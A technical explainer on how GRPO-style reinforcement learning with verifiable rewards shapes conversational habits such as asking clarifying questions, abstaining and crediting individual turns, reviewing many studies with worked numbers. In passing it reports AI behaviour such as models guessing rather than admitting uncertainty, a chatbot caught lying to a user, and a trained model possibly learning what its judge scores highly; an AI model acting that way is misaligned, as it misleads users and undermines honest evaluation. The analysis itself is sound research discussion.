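Prompts don't change a model's weights, so developers who want to change its habits more deeply have to train it. Much recent training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), usually on mathematics and code. RLVR has made models much better at solving problems, but its effect on how they converse is less obvious, because in most of this training nobody replies to the model.

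### From eight answers to one update

The standard RLVR algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It judges each answer by comparing it with the model's other answers to the same problem. One round works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one problem.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
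3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
4. It divides the results by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ.
5. It adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result become less likely.

Steps 3 and 4 produce the *advantage*, which is how much better an answer did than expected:

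$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a model receives the whole snowball problem in one message and writes eight responses, two of which give the correct answer, five hours. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong response gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so training strengthens an irrelevant remark in a correct response as much as the decisive calculation.

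The full objective also keeps each update small. Token $t$ of answer $i$ contributes

$$\min\big(A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ A_i\,\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

and the algorithm averages these contributions over the tokens of each answer, then over the group. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the updated model's probability for token $t$ divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the answer. The clip function limits how much a change can count. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% earns nothing extra. The KL term again penalises drifting too far from the starting model.

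When rewards are only 0 or 1, the standard deviation also determines how strongly a group of answers changes the model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct, the update is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

times the difference between the average direction that makes the correct answers more likely and the average direction that makes the wrong ones more likely. This factor is 0.43 for two correct answers out of eight and 0.50 for four. It is zero if all eight are right or all eight are wrong, so such a group teaches the model nothing. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects to step 4 because it gives some problems more weight than others depending on their difficulty. Leaving out that step changes the size of the updates, but not which answers the algorithm favours.

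### What a clarifying question earns

Suppose one of the six unsuccessful replies to the snowball problem was a question, "Do any of the snowballs melt?" It contains no answer, so the checker gives it 0 and its advantage is −0.58, the same as for a wrong answer. The penalty is fair here because the problem already states how fast the snowballs melt. But if every training problem is complete, the model is never trained on a case in which asking would have been right. It can learn that questions are not rewarded without learning that this depends on the problem.

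Adding incomplete problems to the training data doesn't teach a model to ask for missing information if the checker still rewards only correct answers. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), which tested whether reasoning models ask for such information, gives the example of a user who wants to know how many 60-centimetre tiles to buy for a living room 6 metres long. The answer also depends on the room's width, which the user hasn't given. If a guess of 4 metres is right one time in twenty, guessing has an expected reward of 0.05, while asking for the width earns 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves more generally that if a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", some guess always has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty.

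Asking a question can work better than guessing only if the conversation continues. For example, once the user says the room is 4 metres wide, the model can work out the right number of tiles. Single-turn training doesn't account for this benefit, just as ordinary RLHF doesn't account for the value of the caller's question.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how such training affects whether a model declines to answer. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on problems that another model had made unanswerable. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. The edited version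 leaves out "starting with 1", so many answers are possible, but a model trained only on answerable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

After ordinary training, none of the four models said "I don't know" on more than 2% of 246 unanswerable problems. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Three of the models then gave that answer on 73% to 90% of the test problems, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, stayed at 1%. Accuracy on answerable school mathematics fell by up to five percentage points. So a checkable reward can teach a model to say "I don't know" if some of the training problems call for that answer.

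Developers can also reward a model for saying "I don't know", although that reply doesn't explain what information is missing. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3, the model maximises its expected reward by answering only when it has more than a 30% chance of being right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, especially in larger models.

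### Better scores despite a worse habit

In *ICPO* (January 2026), Wang, Mu and colleagues tested how RLVR affects conversations in which the user reveals a mathematics problem piece by piece. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct with GRPO on complete problems. The trained models answered incomplete requests directly more often and gave fewer clarifying questions or other cautious replies. Their entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, fell to about 0.1, leaving little variation in how they continued a reply.

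Wang and colleagues' method, Illocution-Calibrated Policy Optimization (ICPO), also uses GRPO but adds incomplete problems to the training. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, removes one or two conditions from a problem and then classifies the trained model's reply. On these incomplete problems, a reply that asks, discusses, hedges or refuses earns 1, and one that attempts an answer earns 0. Complete problems keep the usual reward for a correct answer. With this method, entropy stayed at about 0.3.

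The table shows the accuracy of the final reply in conversations and the average score on six tests with complete competition problems.

| Model and test | Before training | Standard RLVR | ICPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, conversations | 17.0% | 26.1% | 32.8% |
| 7B, conversations | 35.4% | 47.2% | 55.4% |
| 1.5B, complete problems | 16.9% | 22.9% | 23.0% |
| 7B, complete problems | 27.7% | 37.8% | 38.2% |

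Wang and colleagues write that standard RLVR degrades multi-turn performance, but their own scores rose by 9.1 points for the small model and 11.8 for the larger one. Both can be true because the test scores only the final reply, when the user has stated every condition. A model that has improved at mathematics can score higher on that reply even if it guessed more often earlier in the conversation.

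Wang and colleagues describe ICPO's 75% improvement as a gain over standard RLVR, but the figure matches its average gain over the models before training, where the relative gains are 93% and 56%. Over standard RLVR, the gains are 26% and 17%, or about 21.5% on average.

ICPO's 8.2-point advantage over standard RLVR in the 7B model's conversations is still a useful improvement. The two methods scored almost equally on complete problems, so better mathematics can't explain the difference. Preserving varied output doesn't fully explain it either, since four other methods that do this without rewarding caution scored between 47.7% and 51.6%. However, the 8.2 points don't measure the damage done by RLVR, because ICPO made the models more cautious than they had been before any training.

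The 7B model's starting score of 35.4% is surprisingly low, given that Li measured 59.8% for the same model on mathematics conversations derived from the same set of school problems. Some of RLVR's gain may therefore come from fixing a problem specific to this test, such as how the model presents its final answer, rather than from improving its conversation.

### Do trained models repeat their mistakes?

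A model with low entropy might also repeat a wrong answer after the user rejects it. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on single mathematics problems and then told it to try again after each mistake. On about 70% of the problems it failed to solve in five turns, it gave the same answer all five times. Training on sequences of attempts instead, with a reward for eventually reaching the correct answer, improved success by up to 14%.

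A later experiment provides contrary evidence. In *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on school mathematics. Training on single attempts worked about as well as training on several when the model had up to eight attempts and was told after each failure that its answer was wrong. The models trained on several attempts generally did worse when they had to answer without feedback.

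The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The second group found that the model trained on single attempts did about as well with eight attempts in one conversation as with eight independent attempts. But they tested at a temperature of zero, where independent attempts at the same problem should be almost identical. If so, seven chances to correct itself hardly helped the model, as one would expect if it kept repeating itself. In both experiments, the user says only that the answer is wrong, without adding information, so the tests measure persistence in error but are of little use for judging whether a model knows when to ask a question.

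### Paying the model to wait

Li's RLAAR method (October 2025) trains the model on whole conversations instead of single messages. In most of them, the simulated user reveals every piece of the problem, and the model gets a reward of 1 if its last reply is correct. In the others, the conversation stops while some pieces are still missing, and the model gets a reward of 1 for writing "Abstain". Training needs no judge because the program controls which pieces are withheld. Li starts with complete problems, then increases the number of pieces from two to five as the model's reward improves.

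The improvement from 62.6% to 75.1% mentioned earlier is for Qwen3-8B. These figures give the model's accuracy when the pieces arrive one by one as a percentage of its accuracy when they arrive in a single message. Its average accuracy in conversation rose from 50.6% to 60.6% across the four kinds of task tested. It also correctly identified 73.4% of the cases where it couldn't solve the problem yet, up from 33.5%. Li trained only on mathematics and code, but accuracy also rose on database queries, from 46.1% to 63.2%, and slightly on tool calls.

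Li then varied how many training conversations stopped early, using the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

| Conversations that stop early | Accuracy in conversation, as a share of single-message accuracy | Correctly held back |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Without any reward for holding back, training improved the first measure but made the model less cautious, as Wang and colleagues also found. This model had practised on conversations, so a lack of such practice can't fully explain the loss of caution. The likely reason is that the model couldn't tell which turn would be the last, and when only a correct final answer earns a reward, answering on every turn is the safe choice.

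Rewarding caution too much is worse than not rewarding it at all. When half the training conversations stopped early, the model abstained 92.8% of the time when it should have, but lost most of its accuracy. Li explains that abstaining is much easier to learn than solving problems, so the model abstains even when it has all the information. A small share of incomplete conversations gave the best balance, but that share may well differ for other models and tasks.

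Imitation was less effective. When Li trained Qwen3-8B to copy Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model abstained correctly in 49.0% of cases, but its accuracy ratio hardly changed (62.7%). RLAAR is also limited as training for dialogue, because a model that answers "Abstain" doesn't ask for the information it needs. The simulated user provides the next piece anyway, but a real user might leave.

### Paying for useful questions

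A more ambitious reward pays the model for asking about what is missing. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, remove details from existing problems and keep a list of them. A language model plays the user, compares each question with the list and assigns a reward:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
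| Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them at once | 1.0 |
| Answers correctly on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Answers wrongly on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

GRPO training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on 400 incomplete problems from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of final answers it gave only after obtaining every missing detail rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, reached 49.5% accuracy but obtained every missing detail in only 11.8% of cases.

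The accuracy figures call for caution. After the same training, the 7B model's score on complete medical questions rose from 65.3% to 93.6%, almost equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. Learning to ask questions shouldn't help when no information is missing, so the training may also have taught the model medicine, or test material may have leaked into the training. The same model also judged the conversations in both training and testing, so the trained model may partly have learned what this judge scores highly.

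Rewarding questions can also lead a model to ask unnecessary ones. On a separate test, the original model answered all the clear requests directly, whereas the trained model answered only 62.5% of them directly and asked a question about the rest. Every published score for these requests is a multiple of one eighth, so the test may have contained as few as eight of them, in which case the drop amounts to three requests. Still, a drop is what one would expect from a reward that penalises answering early more heavily than asking a useless question.

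In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model to help users book restaurants, hotels and trains, using dialogues that contained ambiguous requests. The model received one reward for putting its reasoning and its question in the right format, and another for the quality of the question, which Claude Sonnet 4 judged by criteria such as relevance and clarity. It received no reward for completing a booking, but its success rate with simulated users rose from 25.6% to 46.2%. Conversations also shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8, apparently because a good early question made several later ones unnecessary.

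This result is good evidence for teaching models to ask questions, but weak evidence for GRPO. Acikgoz and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse examples without having it generate new replies. The better conversations included clarifying questions, while the worse ones omitted them and failed. This simpler method reached 45.7%, which is indistinguishable from SpeakRL's 46.2% given the variation between runs. They also trained and tested on material from the same part of one dataset, and their reward does not penalise unnecessary questions.

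These methods are "verifiable" only in a loose sense, because in both studies another language model judges the questions. Zhao and colleagues at least give their judge a list of the missing details to compare the question with.

### Checked answers or human preferences?

RLVR might also improve or damage replies for which no correct answer exists. Ordinary comparisons with RLHF can't settle this, because the two methods usually differ in both the training prompts and the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?* (May 2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues separated these two factors. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time and scored the replies either by checking the answer or with a reward model trained on human preferences. They used PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards instead of comparing answers within a group.

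The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model compares replies to open-ended requests.

| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Checked answer | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Human preferences | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many subjects | Checked answer | 77.6% | 35.1% |
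| Questions from many subjects | Human preferences | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Chat requests | Human preferences | 79.2% | 61.2% |

RLVR on mathematics improved replies to open-ended requests, but training on chat requests with human preferences improved them far more and raised mathematics performance almost as much as RLVR did. Most of the difference in open-ended scores came from the prompts. Replacing checked answers with human preferences on mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points, and then replacing the mathematics prompts with chat requests added another 26.9. Chat requests with checked answers were not tested because such requests have no reference answers.

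The order of training also matters. When Yin and colleagues trained a model first on chat requests and then on checked mathematics answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, but its score on Arena-Hard, a similar test, didn't drop. When the second stage used questions from many subjects, the AlpacaEval score barely changed (60.4%). Adding RLVR to a chat model can therefore weaken its chat skills, but doesn't always.

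The results show that RLHF transfers better than RLVR to open-ended writing, but they don't show that RLHF teaches a model to plan, because these tests measure the quality of single replies.

### Two complaints under one name

RLVR largely fails to teach a model how to converse when it trains on single, complete problems and rewards only correct answers. Such training can raise accuracy in conversation by making the model better at the task, but it gives the model no reason to wait or ask questions. This limitation comes mainly from the choice of problems and rewards. ICPO also trains only on single messages, but it improves conversations because some of those messages are incomplete and caution is rewarded.

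Others mean that a checked result at the end of a conversation is too weak a signal, even if the model trains on the whole conversation. The single-message experiments can't test this. If a program rewarded the caller only for sales, GRPO would still, over enough calls, make the caller more likely to open with a question, because calls that open that way end in a sale more often.

The closest evidence is Li's run in which no conversations stopped early. The model earned a reward only for a correct answer at the end of up to five turns, yet it lost less accuracy in conversation than before training. But Li's simulated user reveals every piece of information whatever the model says, so no single question determines the outcome. In a thirty-turn sales call, a good question in the second turn may determine the outcome, but basic GRPO gives that question the same advantage as the goodbye.

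## Why is it hard to tell which turn decided the outcome?

Basic GRPO rewards every word of a successful sales call equally, so the greeting and the goodbye become more likely along with the question about contracts, even if only the question made a difference. Working out which turns caused a success or failure is called credit assignment. The workshop paper *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Reward Design* (2025) says developers typically train from a final reward alone when they use GRPO or the older PPO on tasks with several turns.

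### Eight calls and ten choices

Suppose the model chooses between two options in each of ten turns of a sales call. Nine of these choices, such as whether to open with "hello" or "good morning", have no effect on the outcome. The other is whether to ask what worries the user. Asking raises the chance of a sale from 20% to 60%, a bigger effect than in the earlier example, so it should be easier to detect. The model makes eight calls and uses each option in four of them.

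Three of the calls might end in a sale: two of the four in which the caller asked, and one of the four in which it didn't. GRPO's formula then gives each successful call an advantage of 1.29 and each failed call an advantage of −0.775. The total push towards asking is

$$2 \times 1.29 - 2 \times 0.775 = 1.03$$

If all three successful calls happened to open with "good morning", the total push towards that greeting is

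$$3 \times 1.29 - 0.775 = 3.10$$

This update favours the greeting three times as strongly as the question. Such coincidences are common, because with three sales in eight calls, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the nine irrelevant choices coincides with all three sales.

The same problem appears if we average over every way the calls could go. The true difference between asking and not asking is 0.4. An estimate from four calls of each kind has a standard error of

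$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{4} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{4}} \approx 0.32$$

For an irrelevant choice, 40% of calls succeed either way. The measured difference is zero on average, but it has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{4}} \approx 0.35$$

If these differences follow a normal curve, each irrelevant choice has about a 25% chance of showing a difference of 0.4 or more in one direction or the other. The chance that at least one of nine does so is

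$$1 - 0.752^9 \approx 92\%$$

The normal curve only roughly fits so few calls, and an exact count gives about 80%. Either way, a group of eight usually contains at least one irrelevant choice that looks as important as the question.

These errors are equally likely in either direction, so over many groups the pushes on the greeting cancel out while the pushes on the question add up. GRPO can therefore still learn to ask, but it needs many calls. By the same approximation, increasing the group from eight calls to 32 would lower the chance of a misleading choice from 92% to 17%, and 64 calls would lower it to about 1%. But for a single starting situation, 64 ten-turn calls require 640 replies from the model and 640 from the simulated user, compared with 80 each for eight calls. Detecting a smaller effect takes far more calls, about sixteen times as many for the same certainty if asking raised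 sales by 10 percentage points instead of 40.

In a real conversation, unlike in ten separate choices, the value of a turn also depends on later turns. A question about worries helps only if the caller uses the answer. If the caller asks about contracts but then praises the low price instead of using the answer, the call may fail, and GRPO will discourage the question along with the mistake.

### Why not go back and try again?

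In mathematics, a program can test a single step directly by having the model finish the same partial solution many times and counting the correct answers. If seven of ten attempts succeed when they start just before a step, but only two of ten succeed when they start just after it, the step was probably a mistake. The partial solution stays the same between attempts, so the test requires only the extra attempts.

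On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, two attempts to buy a product often reach the same page, so a method called GiGPO can compare what the model did next each time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, measured a success rate of 84.1% with GiGPO and 80.1% with GRPO, although results varied by several points between runs. They could not use GiGPO on SOTOPIA, a test in which two models with private goals talk to each other, because separate conversations rarely reach the same state.

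Each reply in a conversation changes what the other person says next. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *MICA* that emotional support conversations typically diverge from the first turn. To compare replies from the same state, a developer must therefore copy the conversation at that point and continue each copy with a different reply. Trying eight replies at each of ten turns would produce $8^{10}$ endings, more than a billion. This copying also requires a simulated user, because no one can reset a real user who has already heard one reply.

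Another option is to train a *critic*, a network that predicts the final reward from the conversation so far. If the predicted chance of a sale rises from 30% to 50% after a question, the question gets credit for the difference. Two earlier methods also avoid giving every turn the same credit. According to Ma and colleagues, ArCHer (2024) estimates the value of whole replies and uses these estimates to train the model token by token. REFUEL, from Gao and colleagues' *Regressing the Relative Future*, uses pairs of conversations that the model generates to estimate how much more future reward one reply leads to than another.

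A critic also needs many conversations before its predictions are useful. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a critic with two methods that give every turn the final reward, GRPO and its close relative RLOO, in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*. In simulated medical consultations, the critic scored 58.4, against 66.4 for GRPO and 65.1 for RLOO. When the model helped write a document, the critic did better than both, scoring 40.6 against 39.3 and 37.4. So a critic doesn't reliably solve the problem, and researchers have looked for other sources of information about individual turns.

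### Scoring every turn

The most direct source is a judge that scores each reply as the conversation goes along. In MICA, which Zhang and colleagues first released as MAPO, a language model tracks three kinds of emotional need in a simulated user. Their values form a point in space, and the point (0, 0, 0) means that the conversation has met all the user's needs. If $\phi_t$ is the distance from that point after turn $t$, the reward for the turn is the progress it made:

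$$r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t$$

MICA gives each reply two kinds of credit. The immediate credit is $r_t$, standardised across all turns in a group of four conversations. The delayed credit adds the rewards of all later turns, each discounted by a further 5%, and MICA compares it only with the delayed credit at the same turn number in the other conversations. The final advantage is the average of the two.

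Suppose a question leaves the user's distance unchanged at 10, and a reply based on the answer then lowers it to 5 and ends the conversation. The question gets no immediate credit but gets a delayed credit of 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. This lets MICA reward a question that only helps later, but an idle remark in the same place would also have received 4.75. MICA can correct for this only by comparing the four conversations, which have already gone in different directions. Without the discount, the delayed credit is the distance before the reply minus the distance at the end. So a reply can get extra credit just because earlier replies upset the user and left more to repair.

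Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models on EMPA, which has 30 cases and allows up to 45 turns per conversation. The table gives the average scores. The two middle columns are for models trained with REINFORCE++, another relative of GRPO, the first with one reward for the whole conversation and the second with a reward for each turn.

| Model | Before training | One reward per conversation | One reward per turn | MICA |
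|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 31.7 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 57.2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 74.2 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

All the training methods used the same number of conversations. Using the judge's score for each turn, instead of only the sum of the scores, added 3.3 to 18.6 points. MICA's way of combining immediate and delayed credit added another 4.6 to 7.9. GRPO did about as well as REINFORCE++ with one reward per conversation, except on the 7B model, where GRPO scored 28.2.

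Combining immediate and delayed credit gave the best score on both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. When only one kind was used, Qwen2.5-7B did better with delayed credit (54.5, compared with 50.8 for immediate), while Qwen3-8B did better with immediate credit (38.5, compared with 36.1 for delayed). Giving delayed credit more weight also made Qwen2.5-7B's conversations longer, from about 27 turns with immediate credit alone to 32 with delayed credit alone.

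These gains may not extend far beyond EMPA, because EMPA scores users' needs on the same three dimensions used in training. On a separate test of emotional intelligence, EQ-Bench, MICA scored only 1.1 points higher than GRPO with Qwen3-32B and 1.2 points higher with Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the training judge with either of two other language models hardly changed the results, but all three judges used the same scale. A model that makes sales calls would need a different measure of progress, such as changes in a simulated user's willingness to buy.

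### Combining turn scores with the final result

When training uses both turn scores and a final reward, one can drown out the other. Suppose the advantages from the final reward typically vary by 10 points and those from the turn scores by 1. If a developer adds them together and then standardises the sum, the turn scores carry about a tenth of the weight. DuCA, a method for training sales agents from Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, standardises the two sets of advantages separately before adding them:

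$$A = \frac{A_{\text{turn}} - \mu_{\text{turn}}}{\sigma_{\text{turn}}} + \frac{A_{\text{session}} - \mu_{\text{session}}}{\sigma_{\text{session}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each set. The turn scores come from simple rules. A reply loses points if it repeats earlier text or copies the sales script too closely. If it does neither, it scores best at around 30 tokens. The session reward depends on whether the simulated customer shows intent to buy and whether the agent made false promises or used prohibited terms.

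DuCA mainly stops the model from neglecting good style while it learns to sell, which is a different problem from the caller's. None of the turn rules rewards a question about contracts, and every turn receives the full session reward, so only the critic's predictions can separate the turn that won the sale from the others.

Yang and colleagues report that DuCA raised the conversion rate (the share of calls that ended in a sale) from 22.88% with GRPO to 24.44%, a relative improvement of 6.82%. The share of replies that repeated earlier turns fell much more, from 15.29% to 2.71%. But a version that added the rewards in the ordinary way had nearly the same conversion rate (24.13%) and even less repetition (1.68%). However, it broke the sales rules somewhat more often, and customers more often noticed that they were talking to a machine.

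The separate standardisation therefore accounts for only 0.31 of the 1.56 percentage points that DuCA gained over GRPO. Yang and colleagues don't report how many test calls they simulated. Detecting a 0.31-point difference at two standard errors would take about 150,000 calls per version, and a 1.56-point difference about 6,000. Training on whole conversations mattered more than the separate standardisation. When the model trained only on single turns, its conversion rate was 21.64%, below the 22.23% before any reinforcement learning, and repetition rose to 41.75%.

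Separate standardisation made a larger difference on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Liu and colleagues' method, iStar, learns a score for each step from pairs of successful and unsuccessful attempts. Training with the final reward alone gave a success rate of 76.6%. Adding the step scores directly to that reward raised the success rate to 81.3%, and standardising the two separately raised it to 89.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, and a shopping site is much more predictable than a customer.

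### Inferring turn scores from final results

Judges and rules require someone to decide in advance what a good turn looks like. Wang and colleagues' method, Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization (ITPO), tries to learn this from final results alone. It trains a copy of the model as a reward model and compares it with a fixed reference model. The score of turn $k$ is

$$R_k = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{k,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{k,t})}$$

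where $\pi_\phi(y_{k,t})$ is the probability that the reward model gives to token $t$ of the reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{k,t})$ is the probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training adjusts the reward model so that these scores add up to a high total in successful conversations and a low total in failed ones. If calls with a question about worries tend to succeed, the reward model will learn to give such questions a higher probability than the reference model does, and their scores will rise.

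The reward model is trained on every group of conversations, whereas GRPO scores each group separately. A greeting that appeared in three successful sales in one group will appear in failures in others, so some of the luck should average out. But the reward model's scores still reflect which replies tend to occur alongside success, and those replies may not be the cause.

The better version, Norm-ITPO, uses the scores only to divide up the final reward. The share of turn $k$ is

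$$w_k = \frac{e^{R_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\eta}}$$

where $\eta$ controls how unequal the shares are. If three turns score 2, 0 and 0 and $\eta$ is 1, the first gets 79% of the reward and the others about 11% each. When a conversation fails completely, there is no reward to divide and every turn gets zero. The method can then identify a bad turn only indirectly, by comparing it with the same turn in successful conversations.

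Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on three tasks with a simulated user. In the mathematics task, a student reveals a problem bit by bit. In the writing task, the model helps write an article the user has in mind, and in the medical task it questions a patient. The table gives each task's RLOO score first and its GRPO score second. The model's scores before training were 25.8, 25.0 and 25.5.

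| How turns share the final reward | Mathematics | Writing | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each turn gets all of it | 29.1 / 26.4 | 37.4 / 39.3 | 65.1 / 66.4 |
| Random shares | 30.0 / 26.6 | 37.8 / 38.5 | 63.2 / 62.0 |
| A language model decides | 28.9 / 30.6 | 42.3 / 42.5 | 66.8 / 63.1 |
| Norm-ITPO | 32.5 / 31.1 | 44.8 / 42.8 | 69.2 / 71.7 |

Dividing the reward among turns at random did about as well as giving every turn the full reward, or worse, which suggests that splitting the reward doesn't help by itself. Norm-ITPO did best in all six comparisons, though its lead over the language-model judge was half a point or less in two of them, which could be chance. It needed an extra model but had no more information about the results than the other methods.

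Wang and colleagues emphasise improvements in a score that subtracts five points for every thousand tokens the model writes. This penalty makes Norm-ITPO's advantage over giving each turn the full reward larger in mathematics and medicine than it would be without the penalty, but smaller in writing, where its model wrote more. For mathematics with RLOO, they report a gain of 34.4%, but more than half of that comes from shorter replies. Accuracy rose by 12%, from 29.1 to 32.5.

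Three experts also picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. Norm-ITPO's scores agreed with 48 of these 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance and 58 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. A chance rate of one in four means the conversations typically had only about four turns, so finding the right one was easier than in a ten-turn call. The experts also judged the quality of the replies, and a well-written reply isn't necessarily the one that changed the outcome.

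Liu and colleagues' iStar gives similar evidence for open-ended conversation. On difficult SOTOPIA scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, Llama-3.1-8B's average score for achieving its goal was 7.16 out of 10 with iStar, compared with 6.68 with GRPO. That is a gain of 0.48 points, or about 7%, not the 48% reported in the paper. When the model talked to a copy of itself, the gain was smaller, from 7.92 to 8.06.

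### Looking ahead from the same conversation

Two other methods pay for a limited number of comparisons from the same state. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, trained chatbots to keep users interested, using data from conversations with characters in an online game. Their method, AT-GRPO, has the model write eight possible replies to the same message. It then continues the conversation after each reply for a few turns, trying two options at each further turn. The score of a reply is

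$$r' = 0.3\,r + 0.7\,\bar{r}_{\text{later}}$$

where $r$ is the simulated user's willingness to continue right after the reply, measured as one minus the probability of ending the chat, and $\bar{r}_{\text{later}}$ is its average at the ends of the imagined continuations. In a ten-turn conversation, AT-GRPO looks five turns ahead at the first turn but only one turn ahead at the ninth. It then picks one of the possible replies at random, continues the real training conversation from there and repeats the process.

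Peng and colleagues give an example in which a user wishes the world would blow up tomorrow. The model trained with GRPO makes a joke, while the one trained with AT-GRPO asks what happened. The probability that the user leaves is 14% after the joke and 22% after the question. But the conversation with the joke ends a few turns later, when the user catches the chatbot in a lie. In the other conversation, the user admits to hating their boss and soon enjoys advice on how to look busy.

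With Qwen2.5-14B, conversations averaged 3.91 exchanges before reinforcement learning, 4.11 after GRPO and 5.23 after AT-GRPO. Both methods compare eight replies to the same message, but GRPO in this experiment scores them only by the user's immediate willingness to continue. The comparison therefore shows that looking ahead helps, but not whether AT-GRPO works better than giving every turn the conversation's final result.

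Part of the gain came from changes to the simulated user. Peng and colleagues started with a basic version of training, which led to conversations averaging 3.90 exchanges, and added their improvements one at a time. Making the simulated user imitate the style of real users and become gradually harder to please raised the average to 4.47. The two changes related to the tree raised it to 5.23, accounting for 57% of the total improvement.

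Five people each had 20 conversations with each model. They talked slightly longer with AT-GRPO's model than with GRPO's (4.95 exchanges against 4.60), but didn't clearly find it more engaging. The engagement scores out of 4 were 2.77 for AT-GRPO's model, 2.72 for GRPO's, and 2.79 for the model without reinforcement learning. AT-GRPO may have taught the model to prolong conversations without making them better.

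AT-GRPO also simulated far more turns than GRPO, about 946 per tree compared with 80, although each training step took only 63% longer. A full tree with eight replies per turn has 4,096 endings after four turns, and each training step with it took six times as long as a GRPO step.

### Replaying a moment with the same user

Ma and colleagues' method, CSTPO (Cognitive-State Transition-Driven Policy Optimization), published in September 2026, saves the simulated user before certain replies, including what the user believes and how they feel. It can then return to the same moment and try something else. For each starting situation, it works as follows:

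1. The model has one complete conversation with the simulated user. Before each reply, it chooses a strategy, such as asking a question, and then writes the reply.
2. The program selects two moments to replay, or four in emotional support. It makes this choice before it sees how the conversation turns out.
3. At each moment, it tries two strategies with two wordings each and continues every version to the end. One of the four is the original conversation, so each moment requires three new continuations.
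4. A critic learns from the results to predict the final reward both before and after the model chooses a strategy.
5. Training adjusts the model's choice of strategy and its wording separately.

For each starting situation, the method needs 7 conversations in persuasion and bargaining and 13 in emotional support, although the replayed conversations share their beginnings.

The critic makes two estimates. $V(x)$ is the expected final reward in situation $x$ before the model chooses a strategy, and $U(x,k)$ is the expected reward once it has chosen strategy $k$. If $Q(x,k,u)$ is the expected reward after the actual words $u$, the advantage of the reply splits into two parts:

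$$Q - V = \underbrace{(U - V)}_{\text{strategy}} + \underbrace{(Q - U)}_{\text{wording}}$$

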